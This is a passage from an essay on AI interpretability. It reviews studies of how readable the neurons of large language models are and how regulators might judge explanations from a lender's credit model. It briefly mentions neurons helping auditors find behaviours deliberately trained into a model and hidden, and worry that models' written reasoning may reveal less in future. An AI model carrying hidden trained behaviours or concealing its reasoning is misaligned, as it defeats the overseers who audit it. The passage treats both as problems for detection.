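Experts who want to know how a model works can't avoid the problem so easily. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026), a review, distinguishes understanding a model's structure from connecting it to what scientists already know. It finds that the first without the second is relatively common. For example, researchers can inspect what a layer of an image network has learned, but often can't relate it to any physically meaningful quantity. Physicists at least have well-tested theories to compare a model with, which a bank lacks when it tries to predict who will repay.

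A model might also use concepts that no human label fits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that people could learn many unfamiliar machine concepts with effort and good teaching. They use the term "alien concepts" for those that matter to the model's behaviour but have no workable translation. Their *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is the conjecture that such concepts don't prevent human understanding. The strong form holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and the weak form holds that they can understand most of it.

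They regard at least the weak form as a precondition for their field, but they don't argue that it is true or define the class of systems. Their hope draws on an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so perhaps people with enough time, notes and good explanations could understand any comparable intelligence. But simulating something is easier than understanding it. The weak form also might not help our applicant, because the part of the model that nobody understands could be the part that led to her refusal.

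### How readable are large networks?

Steerling-8B, with about 8 billion parameters, seems to be the largest model to which researchers have applied any of the formal frameworks described so far. It is an unusually favourable case because its developers designed it to be interpretable, but Barbiero still concludes from his diagram that it includes a residual. Other developers have built models with trillions of parameters without designing them to be interpretable.

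Researchers studying those ordinary networks became much more optimistic in late 2026, though their work is mostly not mathematically formal. For years, they thought individual neurons were too muddled to study. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which unrelated concepts share neurons because the network has more concepts than neurons. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated how well people could explain the neurons of a small language model, and the median score was 0 out of 14.

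Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now argues that this evidence was misread. When Cammarata retrained the image model InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, but the same size and training data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, and Shone and Dunlap's study came out the same month. They measured different things:

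| Study | Models | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Share of neurons with one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately | About 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Increase in the model's prediction loss after switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity | 2.9% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Accuracy of predicting from a description whether a neuron responds to a passage, compared with random text | 95% |
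| Shone and Dunlap | Open models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Sampled cases in which a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |

The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The figure also depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Cammarata sees this as a single job that grew, but a stricter judge might count two or three.

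The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron responds only to the Titanic, the description "boats" would still pick out its passages from random ones. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activity with values simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off, so the descriptions capture much of what neurons do but leave out a good deal.

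Despite these caveats, the results count against Tull and colleagues' 2024 view that nobody was likely to interpret a whole network piece by piece. Several studies with different methods suggest that most pieces mean something. The InceptionV1 result is especially useful because it suggests that developers can make a network more readable through ordinary design choices.

But readable pieces don't necessarily add up to a readable explanation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each *token*, a word or part of a word, if their loss could rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Even in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the strongest 320 neurons in each layer remained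 active for every token. If a bank labelled each of them correctly, the explanation would still be too long to put in a letter.

The connections between a network's parts may also be harder to interpret than the parts. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects that individual neurons don't mix unrelated concepts, but that the channel carrying information between a transformer's layers does. In a string diagram, the boxes would then have clear meanings but the wires would not. The prediction is based partly on small models, but it is a reason not to treat a list of neuron labels as a complete account of a network. Nobody has shown that the labels combine as the formal frameworks require.

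All of these measurements come from models whose parameters are public. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) expects at least some of the methods to carry over to models that companies keep private, but notes that outsiders can't tell whether they do. A court would have the same difficulty with a model that a bank rents from one of these companies.

Partial readings can still be useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into a model and hidden. An auditor of a bank's model could likewise look for neurons that respond to an applicant's neighbourhood, then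 change the address to see whether the decision changes.

Anthropic's interpretability team is putting more effort into uses like these. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how networks work, and now concentrates more on research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Its reasons include recent misbehaviour by AI systems and the worry that models' written reasoning will reveal less in future. The change means that one of the best-equipped teams is giving a complete account lower priority, but given these reasons, it isn't evidence that such an account is impossible.

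### Who answers for the model?

Suppose the lender replaces home ownership with a new fact, N, which is 1 if the applicant lives north of the river. It then approves people when I and (D or N) is true. A two-box diagram of this rule can pass every test in the previous section, and it correctly describes a lender that favours people for living north of the river.

The tests work here, since they reveal the rule. But people have to use ethics, law or knowledge of lending to judge whether the rule is acceptable, and Robbins is right that an explanation can't supply those standards. The diagram also doesn't show who decided to use N. The applicant could learn that only from the bank and its records.

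Barbiero and colleagues claim that their definitions would help verify compliance. This is plausible when a regulator has already stated a rule exactly, such as a ban on using an applicant's address. If a rule uses words like "clear" and "meaningful", somebody first has to define them precisely.

Despite the problems with the trilemma, Rao offers a useful way to do this. A requirement for a particular purpose would specify which cases an explanation must cover, how much error it may contain, what form it may take and how complex it may be. A financial regulator could fill in these blanks differently for refusal letters and for audits:

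| | Refusal letter | Audit for discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Cases covered | The applicant, and anyone who differs from her in one fact | Everyone who applied in the past year |
| Error allowed | None | One decision in 1,000, overall and in each part of town |
| Form | Sentences about facts on the application | A list of if-then rules |
| Greatest length | Three sentences | Fifty rules |

A regulator could show that a bank had failed to meet such a standard, which is hard to do when the law requires only a "clear" explanation. But the regulator has to choose the numbers in the standard, because they can't be derived mathematically. Allowing one error in 1,000 means accepting that decisions about some people won't follow the published rules, and the regulator has to defend that choice to them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same point about research when they call explanations "value-laden",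 because how precise an explanation should be depends on its intended use.

The GDPR, the AI Act and Regulation B don't use any of the formal definitions described here. Barbiero and colleagues' paper on symmetries appeared at a machine learning workshop in 2026, so regulators have had little time to consider it. Such a definition would fit most naturally in the European technical standards for Article 13 of the AI Act, though that article gives the applicant no rights.
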